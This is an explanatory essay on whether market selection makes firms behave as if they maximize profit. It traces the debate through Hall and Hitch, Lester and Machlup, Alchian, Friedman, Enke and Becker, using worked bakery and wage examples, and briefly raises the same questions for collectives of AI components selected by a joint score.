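# Does market selection make firms act as if they maximize profit? The debate and its use as a precedent for AI collectives

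## What it means to say that firms maximize profit, and why it was doubted

A firm maximizes profit if it chooses, from all the actions available to it, the one that yields the highest profit, or the highest expected profit when outcomes are uncertain. Economists assume that firms do this in many of their predictions, such as how a tax, a tariff or a rise in wages will change prices and employment. But few people who run firms describe their work that way, and some deny it. Economists can still keep the assumption as an as-if claim, meaning that they can predict firms' behaviour by assuming maximization, whether or not anyone calculates or intends it. The usual justification for this claim is market selection, the process by which profitable firms survive and grow while unprofitable ones shrink or close.

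### The marginal rule

In textbooks, a firm maximizes profit by expanding output until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the revenue that unit brings in, its marginal revenue. Suppose a bakery pays $24 a day in rent and $8 per cake for flour, fuel and labour, and has to lower its price to sell more cakes.

| Cakes sold per day | Price | Revenue | Revenue added by the last cake | Cost added by the last cake | Profit after rent |
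|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16 | $64 | $13 | $8 | $8 |
| 5 | $15 | $75 | $11 | $8 | $11 |
| 6 | $14 | $84 | $9 | $8 | $12 |
| 7 | $13 | $91 | $7 | $8 | $11 |
| 8 | $12 | $96 | $5 | $8 | $8 |

The sixth cake adds $9 to revenue and $8 to cost, so it is worth baking. The seventh would also cost $8 but would add only $7 to revenue, because the lower price applies to all seven cakes. The bakery therefore makes the most profit by selling six cakes at $14 each. The rent does not affect this choice, because a higher rent lowers the profit on every line of the table by the same amount.

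When output can vary smoothly, the rule becomes an equation. Let P be the price, MC the marginal cost and e the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. Marginal revenue is P(1 − 1/e), and setting it equal to marginal cost gives P = MC × e/(e − 1), if e is greater than one. At a price of $14 the bakery's elasticity is 7/3, and the formula gives $8 × 7/4 = $14. The equation sets price as a markup on marginal cost, so a baker who always charged 1.75 times the direct cost of a cake would maximize profit without having heard of the rule, as long as the elasticity stayed at 7/3.

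But to apply the rule on purpose, the baker has to know how many cakes would sell at prices the shop has never charged. The first serious attack on the assumption that firms maximize profit came from economists who asked businessmen whether they had this kind of knowledge.

### What businessmen said about their prices

In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists interviewed businessmen about running their firms, and in 1939 two of the group, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published the answers on pricing. They reasoned that the marginal rule applies only if the people in charge make some estimate of demand, even an implicit one, and try to equate marginal revenue and marginal cost. The passages reprinted in a blog post, *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013), show little sign of either. Most of the businessmen were "vague about anything so precise as elasticity". Many, perhaps most,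 did not try to estimate marginal cost, and most of those who did thought it had little to do with pricing.

They described a rule of thumb that Hall and Hitch named "full cost". The firm starts from the direct cost of a unit, adds a percentage for overheads such as rent, and then adds a customary profit, often 10 percent. 宮坂 (Miyasaka) translated the article and its tables into Japanese in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*. The tables cover 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. Of the 38 firms, 12 kept to full cost in all circumstances, 15 kept to it in normal times, and three accepted it in principle but could not hold to it in a long slump. Only one firm seemed to behave more or less as in a textbook. Only two of the 30 adherents would charge more than full cost when orders exceeded what they could make, which is when a maximizer has most reason to raise the price. The adherents' reasons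 for following the rule included fear of competitors and, in eight cases, a half-moral objection to selling below cost.

Hall and Hitch warned that their sample was too small to prove anything. It leaned heavily towards manufacturing, and because they had met the firms through personal introductions, the men they spoke to were probably more reflective than average. They also saw that keeping a price steady can be profitable. If a firm raises its price, its rivals may keep theirs and take its customers. If it cuts its price, they may cut theirs too, and it gains little. Marginal revenue then drops abruptly at the current price. Suppose the last cake sold brings in $11 and the next would bring in only $5. The current price is then the most profitable one for any marginal cost between those figures. As long as its marginal cost stayed in that range, a firm that left its price alone out of habit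 would be doing what a profit maximizer would do.

Outside such a range the two procedures can give different prices. Suppose the baker prices by full cost and takes six cakes as a normal day's output. Each cake has a direct cost of $8 and a $4 share of the rent, and the baker adds $2 for profit, so the price is $14, the same as under the marginal rule. Now the landlord raises the rent from $24 to $36. Under the marginal rule the bakery still sells six cakes at $14 and breaks even. Under full cost the rent comes to $6 a cake, so the baker raises the price to $16, sells four cakes and loses $4 a day. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, made the general point that a price based on full cost alone could maximize profit "only by accident, not by design".

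But Heflebower also doubted that firms ignored demand as thoroughly as their formula suggests. A firm usually adds a margin that it has found workable given its rivals' costs and conduct, so demand affects the price through the size of the margin. General Motors computed an elaborate cost-based standard price for its cars but generally charged less.

Later surveys make it hard to attribute the Oxford answers to a small sample or to the Depression. In *What Firms' Surveys Tell Us about Price-Setting Behavior in the Euro Area*, Fabiani, Druant and colleagues used central-bank surveys of more than 11,000 firms and found that most prices follow markup rules. This alone is not evidence against maximization, since the marginal rule can also take the form of a markup. Maximization depends on which cost the firm marks up, and Altomonte (2015) offers sharper evidence on this from a survey of more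 than 14,000 European firms. Among those that set their own prices, roughly 75 percent added their markup to total cost, including overheads, and 25 percent added it to variable or marginal cost.

Open-ended interviews suggest that firms apply such rules loosely. Liberty Street Economics' *How Businesses Set Prices* (2025) reports conversations with 33 senior decision-makers in the United States. Virtually all of them had a target margin, but almost none applied it mechanically. They accepted lower margins to protect sales and took higher ones when demand was strong, and one retailer had tried a 7 percent increase in one or two shops to see how customers would respond. Those who talked about elasticity cited it as a reason not to pass on cost increases, but did not use it to calculate a markup. These decision-makers pay attention to profit and adjust towards it, but they do much less than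 choose the most profitable of all available prices.

### Lester and Machlup

The dispute widened in 1946, when the *American Economic Review* published an attack on the marginal rule by Richard Lester and a defence by Fritz Machlup. Lester wrote about employment. Under the marginal rule, an employer hires until the last worker adds as much to revenue as he costs in wages, so the employer should cut jobs when wages rise. The employers who answered Lester's questionnaires did not report reasoning this way, and his findings implied that wages had almost no effect on how many workers a firm wanted.

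Machlup replied that people can act on quantities they never calculate and could not name. He gave the example of a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist modelling the manoeuvre would need the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, but the driver simply judges the situation and overtakes. A businessman could likewise weigh marginal cost against marginal revenue without knowing those terms, and a questionnaire that used them would not detect this.

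This is a fair objection to the questionnaires, but it shows only that a businessman might weigh such things without using the economists' terms, not that he does. Hall and Hitch had specifically reported that most of their informants made no such estimate "even implicitly". The comparison with a driver also overstates how well a businessman can judge. A driver overtakes often and learns at once whether he judged well, whereas a firm may seldom change its prices or workforce and may never find out what another choice would have earned.

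Machlup later changed his position. In *Theories of the Firm* (1967), he apologized for having written in 1946 as if the theory were about real businessmen whom one could interview. He now held that the firm in price theory is a mental link between a cause, such as a higher wage, and an effect, such as a higher price. He distinguished asking what a price will be from asking how a rise in wages will affect it. The theory was built to answer the second question for an industry's product, such as cotton textiles, and could offer at most a guess for a single company.

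He gave two reasons why it should succeed with the third. First, where firms are numerous, only some of them need to react as the theory describes. Second, where newcomers keep profits down to the bare minimum, a firm that earns less than it could is making a loss. The second reason is already an argument from selection, and Machlup admitted a weakness in it. He called competition "effective" when it has this result, so he assumed by definition what he needed to show. He also granted that very many firms face no such pressure. This applies to most of the businessmen in the Oxford interviews, since by Heflebower's count only 13 of the 38 worked in industries with many sellers.

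Machlup judged the debate a draw, but others wanted to change the question. Milton Friedman rejected questionnaires as a test of the theory, and Armen Alchian argued that the market can select profitable firms whether or not anyone in them tries to maximize profit. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) quotes Alchian's later judgment that both Lester and Machlup had taken "irrelevant positions".

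### Selection, and three claims that rest on it

Selection depends on variation and retention. Suppose a bakery's owner adds $2 to the full cost of a cake because his father did. Bakeries in other neighbourhoods, with the same costs and similar customers, add nothing or add $5. This difference between firms is variation. At the original rent of $24, the bakery that adds $2 earns $12 a day, the one that adds nothing earns $8, and the one that adds $5 earns $3. If an owner needs $5 a day to stay in the trade, the bakery earning $3 closes, while the one earning $12 has the most money to open a second shop. This difference in survival and ability to grow is selection. It changes the trade as a whole only if the second shop also adds $2 and the owner still does so next year. This persistence or copying of behaviour is retention. If every baker picked a new margin at random each January, one year's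 closures would have no effect on the next year's pricing.

The $2 margin spreads in this story even though no one compares marginal revenue with marginal cost. How much that proves depends on which of three claims is being defended. The survivor claim is that the firms that survive competition behave in ways that maximize profit, or nearly do. The aggregate claim is that an industry's prices and output move as they would if every firm maximized profit. The new-conditions claim is that a surviving firm would also find the profit-maximizing action after its circumstances change. Writers on both sides have often switched between these claims without saying so, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

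Suppose there are only two known ways to bake a day's bread. The first takes four workers and one oven, and the second takes two workers and two ovens. A worker costs $10 a day and an oven $20, so the bread costs $60 either way, and bakeries of both kinds stay in business. Then the wage rises to $15. Bread now costs $80 by the first method and $70 by the second. No baker changes method, but the bakeries with four workers lose money and close, those with two workers expand, and the price settles at $70. If every baker had been a perfect maximizer, all of them would have used the second method and the price would also have settled at $70. Both the survivor claim and the aggregate claim therefore hold in this example. Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used a similar case against the questionnaires, arguing that every employer may truthfully say that he does not adjust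 his workforce to the wage, while the average workforce adjusts anyway.

Suppose the wage then falls to $5. The first method would now cost $40 and the second costs $50, but the surviving bakeries have only ever used the second, and they keep using it. The new-conditions claim fails for every one of them. It also failed after the first change, because the bakeries that survived it already had the right number of ovens. Unless a newcomer happens to try the first method, the aggregate claim now fails too, because the closures removed the variation on which the first adjustment depended.

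On this reading, Lester and Machlup were partly answering different questions, so both could have been right. Lester's evidence from employers was about how a given firm responds to a new wage, while Machlup ended up defending a prediction about an industry of many firms.

The same three questions arise for an AI collective, meaning several AI components, such as model instances with different roles, whose joint output receives a single score. They arise because training or search can keep the groups that score well even if no component pursues the score. The first question is whether the groups that remain are the ones whose behaviour scores highest. The second is whether their joint output changes as it would if one system were steering toward the score. The third is whether such a group would still find the best action after its task changed.

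## Alchian: the market picks survivors whether or not anyone maximizes

Armen Alchian first gave his answer to Lester and Machlup in a classroom. Alchian (2006), in *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty*, recalled teaching their articles to graduate students in Los Angeles and complaining that the two men should have read Darwin. A colleague pressed him to write his remarks down, and Milton Friedman encouraged him to publish them. In the paper, published in June 1950, Alchian proposed dropping the assumption that anyone maximizes profit but keeping the economist's predictions about wages, taxes and prices.

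### Why "maximize profit" does not pick an action

The businessmen's answers to questionnaires did not trouble Alchian much. He thought only one attack on the assumption that firms maximize profit had done real damage, and this was the econometrician Gerhard Tintner's. In the early 1940s Tintner had argued that an owner who cannot foresee results cannot follow the instruction "maximize profit".

When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges for different actions usually overlap. Suppose a baker can take a stall at a fair, which will earn $30 in sunshine and lose $10 in rain, or stay in the shop, which will earn $9 in sunshine and $7 in rain. Anyone can see by evening which choice would have earned more, but neither is the highest-profit choice when the baker has to decide that morning.

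If sun and rain are equally likely, the stall has the higher expected profit, $10 against $8, so maximizing expected profit does pick an action. Alchian thought this rule evaded the problem, because an average leaves out the spread. A baker with $5 in the till and no credit could lose the business on one wet day. Staying in the shop would reflect a preference about risk rather than a mistake about profit, and the instruction to maximize profit does not supply that preference. Expected profit also depends on probabilities that the baker may not know. Alchian's definition of uncertainty included both poor foresight and people's inability to solve problems with many variables, even problems that have a definite best answer. An observer who knew all the odds could still use expected profit to judge firms, but Tintner's objection is that the owners cannot use it to choose what to do.

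Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organization financed mainly by the US Air Force, where Charles Hitch of the Oxford interviews directed the economists. Aircraft contractors predicted their costs from a "learning curve", log₁₀ m = a + b log₁₀ N, in which m is the labour per pound of aircraft needed to build the Nth plane. On the usual curve, labour falls by 20 percent each time the number of planes doubles, which makes b about −0.32. Alchian tested such curves on wartime fighters and bombers and found that, for a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions missed by 25 percent on average. With errors that large, a planner who expects one design to take 10 million hours of labour and its rival 11 million has no sound basis for choosing between them. Alchian concluded that a choice was reliable only if the alternatives differed by more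 than the likely error.

RAND's analysts also could not agree on what to maximize. In January 1950 they presented a study of intercontinental bombing that compared systems by money spent, weight of aircraft lost and number of crews lost, each per unit of damage inflicted. They relied mainly on money, which appalled Air Force critics, nearly all of them former aircrew. Levallois connects this "criteria problem" with Alchian's 1950 paper. But by November 1949 Alchian was already writing to Friedman about a revised draft, so the reception of the bombing study cannot have prompted the paper. The aircraft cost study, which he had completed by 1949, is the more convincing source. Alchian continued to distrust planners' optima. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (1954), he and Kessel warned that such analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft.

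### Positive profit, measured against actual rivals

Owners make or lose money even when they cannot identify the most profitable action, so Alchian took realized positive profit as the test of survival. A firm stays in business if it makes a profit, whether through reasoning or luck, and disappears if it makes losses. Alchian insisted that this is a weaker requirement than maximum profit and complained that economists had confused the two.

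How efficient a firm must be to survive depends on the other firms. Suppose bakeries use three methods, which cost $5, $6 and $7 a loaf, and nobody has tried a fourth that would cost $4. If the price settles at $5.50, only the bakeries with a cost of $5 survive, even though their bread costs 25 percent more to make than it could. If a newcomer then finds the $4 method and expands until the price drops below $5, those bakeries close too, though they are no less efficient than before. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," and compared the situation to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if none of the runners tries hard.

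Machlup later argued that, because of newcomers, positive profit and maximum profit would be the same. Alchian had already dismissed this argument in 1950, saying that it hid an important difference behind a very implausible assumption. The argument works only if some firms already use the best method and produce enough to set the price.

### The travellers and the coin-tossers

To find out how much selection could do alone, Alchian temporarily removed all foresight and motive from his model. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that before long everyone still moving will be on it. Those travellers were only lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. If someone then moves the gasoline to another road, the travellers stranded there start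 up again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no one has changed course. Alchian said that the environment had "adopted" the travellers, rather than the travellers adapting to it.

The prediction fails if nobody took the right road. With 5,000 travellers and 20 roads, someone almost certainly did, but with a million roads the chance that anyone did is about one in 200. Alchian said the travellers must be varied, but he had no measure of how varied real firms are compared with the actions open to them. The second half of the story also requires the stranded travellers to still be in their cars when the gasoline arrives. A firm that runs out of money has usually closed by the time conditions turn in its favour, as the bakeries with four workers had when the wage fell.

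Alchian argued that luck could explain even long-lived firms and inherited fortunes, using a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss no longer leads. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and that if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years.

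These figures are easy to check. The leader's margin rises or falls by one with equal chance at each toss, which makes it a random walk. Kostinski and Amir (2015), in *An elementary derivation of first and last return times*, derive the probability that such a walk has not yet returned to zero after n steps. For large n it is close to √(2/(πn)). With 28,800 tosses a day, 365 days a year and a million pairs, the formula gives these numbers:

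| Time played | Tosses | Pairs still playing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 246 |
| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

Alchian's figures are somewhat too high, but he was right that the number of surviving pairs falls slowly, and his argument depends on that. In every pair still playing, one person has been ahead since the first toss and would look like a consistently better player. Because the number of pairs halves only when the number of tosses quadruples, a pair that has lasted a century has an even chance of lasting another three centuries. Old firms could therefore outlast young ones even if no firm were better than any other. Alchian concluded only that nobody can infer skill from a firm's hundred years in business without knowing how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He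 added that there might even be fewer long-lived firms than pure chance would produce.

The coin game and the journey from Chicago support different points. The travellers who keep moving are on the same road, and an economist who knows where the gasoline is can predict which of them will last. Borel's surviving pairs share only their luck, so one can predict how many will remain but not which. Levallois compares this to the physics of gases, where molecules move erratically but the gas has a predictable pressure, and he argues that Alchian's theory was statistical first and biological only second. Alchian remarked in a footnote that atoms and electrons do not know the laws of nature, and he later told Edith Penrose, who had criticized the comparison with biology, that his theory did not depend on that comparison. But averaging alone gives no reason to expect survivors to be efficient. We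 can expect that only if firms differ in some lasting way that affects their profits, as the travellers' roads differ.

### A wage rise to which no firm responds

Alchian applied the argument to Lester's question about wages. He gave no figures, but a simple example shows the steps. Half the firms in an industry use 6 units of labour and 4 of capital to make a batch of goods, and the other half use 4 of labour and 6 of capital. Labour and capital each cost 1 per unit at first. Then the wage rises to 1.5, and a batch sells for 12.5.

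| | Labour-heavy firms | Capital-heavy firms |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital per batch | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 |
| Cost per batch before the rise | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per batch after the rise | 13 | 12 |
| Profit per batch at a price of 12.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The labour-heavy firms close. Average labour per batch falls from 5 to 4, and if the survivors make up the lost output, the industry employs 20 percent fewer people. Every survivor could truthfully tell Lester that it had not adjusted its methods to the wage. Before the wage rose, the average firm used 5 units of each input, though no actual firm did. Alchian used Alfred Marshall's term "representative firm" for such a set of averages. He predicted only that the averages would shift as the make-up of the industry changed, and did not claim that any one firm would change.

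The result depends on the price. At a price of 14, the labour-heavy firms would earn 1 per batch and the capital-heavy firms 2. Both would make a positive profit and survive, so average labour use would fall only if the more profitable firms grew faster. Alchian expected this, but he wrote of probabilities of survival and growth and gave no rates.

The result also depends on what firms have tried. Suppose that a third method, with 3 units of labour and 7 of capital, would work equally well, but no firm uses it. It would also have cost 10 before the rise, so no one had a reason to look for it, but now it would cost 11.5. An industry of perfect maximizers would adopt it and cut labour to 3, while selection among the existing firms would cut labour only to 4. An economist who assumed maximization would correctly predict that labour use falls, but would predict a fall of 2 units instead of the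 actual 1.

Alchian did not show that selection had produced such a result in any actual industry. In a footnote he called his preliminary empirical work "very convincing" and left the details for another occasion.

### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian thought that businessmen act with purpose rather than at random, and he added their purposes back into his analysis in the second half of the paper. In his account, they want profits but cannot work out how to get them, so they copy what successful firms have in common. He used this copying to explain the conventions that the Oxford economists had found, such as the customary markup, and others such as following a rival's price or keeping to a "proper" advertising policy. Copying also protects managers, because a failure is easier to excuse if they followed custom than if they departed from it.

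Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation preserves some practices as heredity preserves traits, so a bakery's markup can outlast the bakery if its neighbours copy it. Imitation also produces some innovation, because a firm that copies badly may hit on something better, which others then copy.

An imitator, however, can see that a rival is succeeding but has to guess why. The leaders in Borel's game have no technique worth learning, so a player who studied them would pick up only their mannerisms. Imitation can therefore preserve behaviour without preserving whatever caused the success. Alchian also did not explain what keeps a firm's own methods the same from year to year, which Penrose and later critics considered a serious gap.

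Another reason Alchian doubted full-cost pricing is that a firm can choose a price meant to cover its costs, but whether it does depends on how much the firm sells. The baker who raised the price of a cake to $16 after the rent increase followed the rule and lost $4 a day. Alchian compared full-cost pricing to trying to control a car's speed by setting the speedometer needle by hand.

Businessmen can also experiment. A baker who sells four cakes a day can try five, six and seven, see that profit peaks at six, and stay there. Alchian named two conditions under which such trial and error leads to the best position. The searcher must be able to tell whether each trial succeeded, and no step on the way to the best position can make things worse. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can crawl to the top of its rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first or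 jump to another rock. Suppose the baker earns $12 a day from six cakes and could earn $40 from a wholesale business selling 60, but would lose money on anything between 10 and 50 because a second oven would stand half empty. A baker who adds one cake at a time and keeps only the changes that raise profit will never reach 60.

Changing conditions make it harder to learn from trial and error. If the baker tries a seventh cake in the week a competitor closes, profit may rise, but the baker cannot know whether the extra cake helped. Alchian thought that such an owner can judge results only as tolerable or intolerable, and that trial and error then "becomes survival or death". In his view, success emerges across the economy through a "blanketing shotgun process", in which many firms try many things, rather than through any single firm's gradual search. If many grasshoppers are scattered over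 the mound, one may start on the highest rock, but later models of local peaks and luck give reasons why its position need not be the one that spreads.

### What Alchian declined to claim

Alchian stressed that he was not denying purposeful behaviour, and he did not want economists to give up marginal analysis. They could still use cost and demand curves to work out which kinds of firm would survive a change, as long as they did not assume that businessmen had the same curves in mind.

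Alchian did not claim that selection brings firms to the optimum. It might push the survivors "toward the unknowable optimum", he wrote, but an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses to change will converge on what they would have done with perfect foresight. The market can select only from actions that someone has tried. He added that confidence in the predicted effect of a tax or a minimum wage should depend on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand, which the firms and the economist may not know.

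Alchian therefore did not hold the strict survivor claim. His survivors are better than their actual rivals, but they may still not be very good. He defended a modest version of the aggregate claim, about the direction in which an industry's averages move. He did not make the new-conditions claim for individual firms, and the travellers in his example never change roads.

Economists have often credited Alchian with a stronger claim than he made. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, protested that Alchian had "carefully and clearly rejected" the idea that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms, and blamed the confusion mainly on readers who took Friedman's interpretation at face value. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib in 2021, traced the label "Alchian thesis" to a 1980 book by Mark Blaug. Econlib's short biography, *Armen A. Alchian*, still credits him with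 the view that surviving firms have come close to maximizing. Levallois likewise writes that in Alchian's account, industries tend to consist only of maximizers. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026), a study of American car dealers, cites Alchian and Friedman together for the view that surviving firms behave as if they were optimizing.

Alchian's 1950 paper supports Kay, but Alchian himself contributed to the confusion. In recollections of his classroom remarks, he wrote that competitive trial and error "will evolve toward the fittest", and that the fittest are the firms economists describe as profit maximizers. He left out the grasshopper and the warning about convergence.

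The two readings lead to different conclusions about any practice that survives. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, accept that firms cannot operate as rational maximizers, but suggest that the caution and excessive bureaucracy of profitable firms may make them more efficient. They treat the persistence of these traits as strong evidence for this. Alchian's own examples give reason to doubt the inference. A bureaucratic firm may have lasted because its bureaucracy helps, but it may also have been lucky, or never have faced a rival that tried to operate without that bureaucracy.

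## Friedman, Enke and Becker: why economists may assume maximization anyway

Friedman had encouraged Alchian to publish, but he did not share Alchian's wish to drop the assumption of maximization. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that economists could keep the assumption if its predictions were good enough, whatever businessmen said about their own reasoning.

### Testing a theory by its predictions

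Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions match experience for the kind of event it is meant to explain. He illustrated this with the formula for falling bodies, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen in feet, t is the time in seconds and g is about 32. Physicists derive the formula for a vacuum, but a compact ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after almost exactly two seconds, as the formula implies, even though the air presses on it with 15 pounds per square inch. A feather takes far longer. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so one can't find out whether the formula will work by measuring the pressure, only by dropping objects and timing them.

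Friedman added that a useful theory must leave out almost everything. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists include costs and ignore eye colour because costs make more difference to what happens. He thought they could know this only by comparing predictions.

On this view, the Oxford economists and Lester had asked businessmen the wrong kind of question. Friedman compared it to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. The answers might suggest a new hypothesis but could not test one. However, Lester had also offered the kind of evidence Friedman wanted, citing changes in employment after Germany's Papen plan and after changes in American minimum wages. Lester thought these contradicted the marginal rule. Friedman acknowledged this evidence in a footnote, where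 he observed that George Stigler's was the only other paper in the debate to mention it, but he did not examine it himself.

Friedman accepted that the assumption could work for one question about a firm and mislead on another. He predicted that economists could work out how a cigarette tax would affect prices by treating the cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning sellers of an identical product who each take the market price as given. That approach would have failed during the Second World War, when costs rose and the government capped prices. Perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but the companies produced many more. Friedman thought each company wanted to protect its brand and market share. It is therefore risky to rely on the assumption for questions on which nobody has yet checked it.

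### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman's best-known examples are the leaves on a tree and a billiard player. We can predict where the leaves will be densest by supposing that each one seeks as much sunlight as its neighbours allow, knows the relevant physics and can move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the supposition correctly implies that they will be denser on the south side unless something shades it. More leaves grow or survive where there is more sun, so passive growth produces the same pattern as deliberate choice would.

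Similarly, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he calculates the best angles from complicated formulas, even though he may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman trusted this prediction because he thought a player who could not somehow reach the same result would not be an expert.

Friedman thought it "only a short step" from the leaves and the billiard player to firms, but the two examples support different claims. The prediction about leaves concerns the whole tree. If someone builds a wall on the south side, the leaves in its shade stay where they are, and the pattern changes only as some die and others grow. A billiard player faces a new arrangement of balls at almost every shot and still plays well. If firms are like leaves, an industry may satisfy the aggregate claim after a delay, even though no firm adapts. The new-conditions claim requires firms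 to be like the player. But a player has to beat good opponents to be regarded as an expert, whereas a firm can stay in business by being no worse than its rivals.

In his argument from selection, Friedman wrote that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". The firm prospers and gains resources to expand whenever its behaviour happens to match what an informed maximizer would do. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and can survive only if someone supplies more from outside. In a footnote, he accepted Tintner's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance, and said he meant "expected returns", a term broad enough to cover several ways of ranking risky prospects.

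Friedman gave this argument in one paragraph, with no model or data. It sets a higher standard for survival than Alchian's, since a bakery that earns $9 a day when it could earn $12 is not maximizing but is not losing resources either. Also, nothing makes a firm repeat behaviour it arrived at by chance, a problem Sidney Winter later developed.

### Which of Friedman's reasons carries the weight

Friedman considered it "even more important" than the evidence from selection that economists had applied the maximization assumption to countless problems without contradiction. He admitted that this record was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through articles and memoranda not written to test the assumption. He took the assumption's long use, and the lack of any widely accepted alternative, as strong indirect evidence of its worth.

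This is itself an argument from survival: the assumption has lasted among economists, so it is probably a good one. But an assumption can also last because students learn it from their teachers, or because its users seldom look for cases where it fails. To rule out these explanations, Friedman would have needed a count of how often economists had made predictions that could have failed, and he had none.

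Friedman's case for assuming maximization rests on its record of predictions. If that record is as good as he believed, economists could still assume maximization wherever it had predicted well, even if markets turned out to be poor at removing unprofitable firms. A builder can likewise use the formula for falling bodies without knowing why air hardly slows a brick. But if the predictions failed, economists would have to reject the assumption by Friedman's own rule, however strong selection was. Selection matters most where there is no record, such as when a new kind of tax is imposed on a new industry, because it may then be the only reason to expect the assumption to work. The strength of that reason depends on how strongly the industry removes firms that earn less than the maximum profit.

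### Enke: strong competition raises the standard

Stephen Enke, whom Alchian had thanked for criticism of his paper, had already offered the step missing from Friedman's paragraph. In a 1951 article quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), he wrote that in the long run active competition tends to leave only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, whether by luck or by skill. Firms that do less well cannot earn normal profits, the return an owner needs to stay in the trade.

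To illustrate Enke's step, suppose that baking q loaves a day costs a bakery 100 + q²/100 dollars, including the owner's normal return. The $100 is for rent and other fixed costs, and the second term grows faster than output because the staff and oven come under strain. For each price of a loaf, we can work out which outputs at least break even and which is the most profitable.

| Price of a loaf | Outputs that at least break even | Most profitable output |
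|---|---|---|
| $2.90 | 40 to 250 | 145 |
| $2.50 | 50 to 200 | 125 |
| $2.05 | 80 to 125 | 102.5 |
| $2.00 | 100 only | 100 |

At $2.90 a bakery can be far from the best output and still cover its costs. But profitable bakeries open more shops and new bakeries enter, so the supply of bread grows and the price falls. At $2.50 the bakeries that make 40 or 250 loaves have closed. At $2.00 only those that make 100 loaves can cover their costs, and 100 is also what a maximizer would choose. No bakery has to calculate the best output, as long as some happen to make about 100 loaves and keep doing so.

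Enke's argument takes competition further than Alchian's. Alchian's survivors had to be better than their actual rivals, and he refused to assume that this would bring them to the maximum. In Enke's argument, new bread keeps arriving until the price falls to the lowest possible cost. That requires intense competition, so Enke restricted the argument to industries that have it, excluding "isolated monopolies". A village's only bakery can survive with almost any habit if it can charge $2.90 indefinitely.

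Even where competition is intense, Enke's argument, like Alchian's, covers only methods that someone is already using. Competitive pressure also weakens as firms approach the best output. At a price of $2.00, a bakery that makes 90 loaves instead of 100 loses $1 a day, and one that makes 95 loses 25 cents. An owner might not notice such losses for years, and meanwhile a change in the price of flour or the size of the town may shift the best output. Enke's "almost or completely" allows for small errors, but not for the large error a surviving firm could make after a large change in conditions.

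Enke concluded that economists could make "aggregate predictions as if each and every firm knew" how to secure the largest long-run profit. Blume and Easley treat whether economists can do this as a separate question from whether the surviving firms are maximizers, and they credit Tjalling Koopmans with an early doubt about inferring one from the other. Gary Becker defended predictions about a whole market without first showing that anyone in it comes close to maximizing.

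### Becker: what a budget does without a maximizer

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Becker asked how far economists' usual predictions still hold if people choose irrationally but cannot spend more than they have. His main example was the law of demand, the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

Suppose many buyers each have $100 to spend on apples and pears, which cost $1 each. Each buyer spends all the money on a combination picked at random, with every combination that costs $100 equally likely. On average, they buy 50 apples. If the price of apples doubles to $2, each buyer can afford at most 50 apples, and the average falls to 25. The buyers obey the law of demand as a group, though none of them compares prices or prefers one fruit to the other.

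Peck (2006) proved that average demand slopes downward whatever the probabilities of the random choices, not only when every combination is equally likely. This holds both when buyers' incomes stay fixed and when they receive compensation for the higher price. With fixed incomes, if buyers spend on average a share s of an income I on apples at price p, they buy sI/p apples, which falls as p rises. This requires only that a higher price does not itself lead them to spend a larger share on apples.

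Individual buyers are much less predictable than the group. After the price doubles, one buyer in four will buy more apples than before, by chance. But with 10,000 buyers, the average will almost always be within half an apple of 25.

Becker also considered buyers who keep their old habits instead of choosing at random. The table compares four groups that each bought 50 apples on average at the old price.

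| Buyers | Average apples at $1 | Average apples at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random along the budget line | 50 | 25 |
| Started with random amounts and keep to them if they can pay | 50 | 37.5 |
| Maximize, and like best to spend half their money on each fruit | 50 | 25 |
| Maximize, and want equal numbers of apples and pears | 50 | 33.3 |

All four groups buy fewer apples. The budget determines the direction of the change, but its size depends on habits or tastes. A limited budget forces people to change only when they can no longer afford what they were buying, so even the direction is uncertain for habitual buyers when a price falls. If apples dropped to 50 cents, they could all keep buying the same number and spend the savings on pears.

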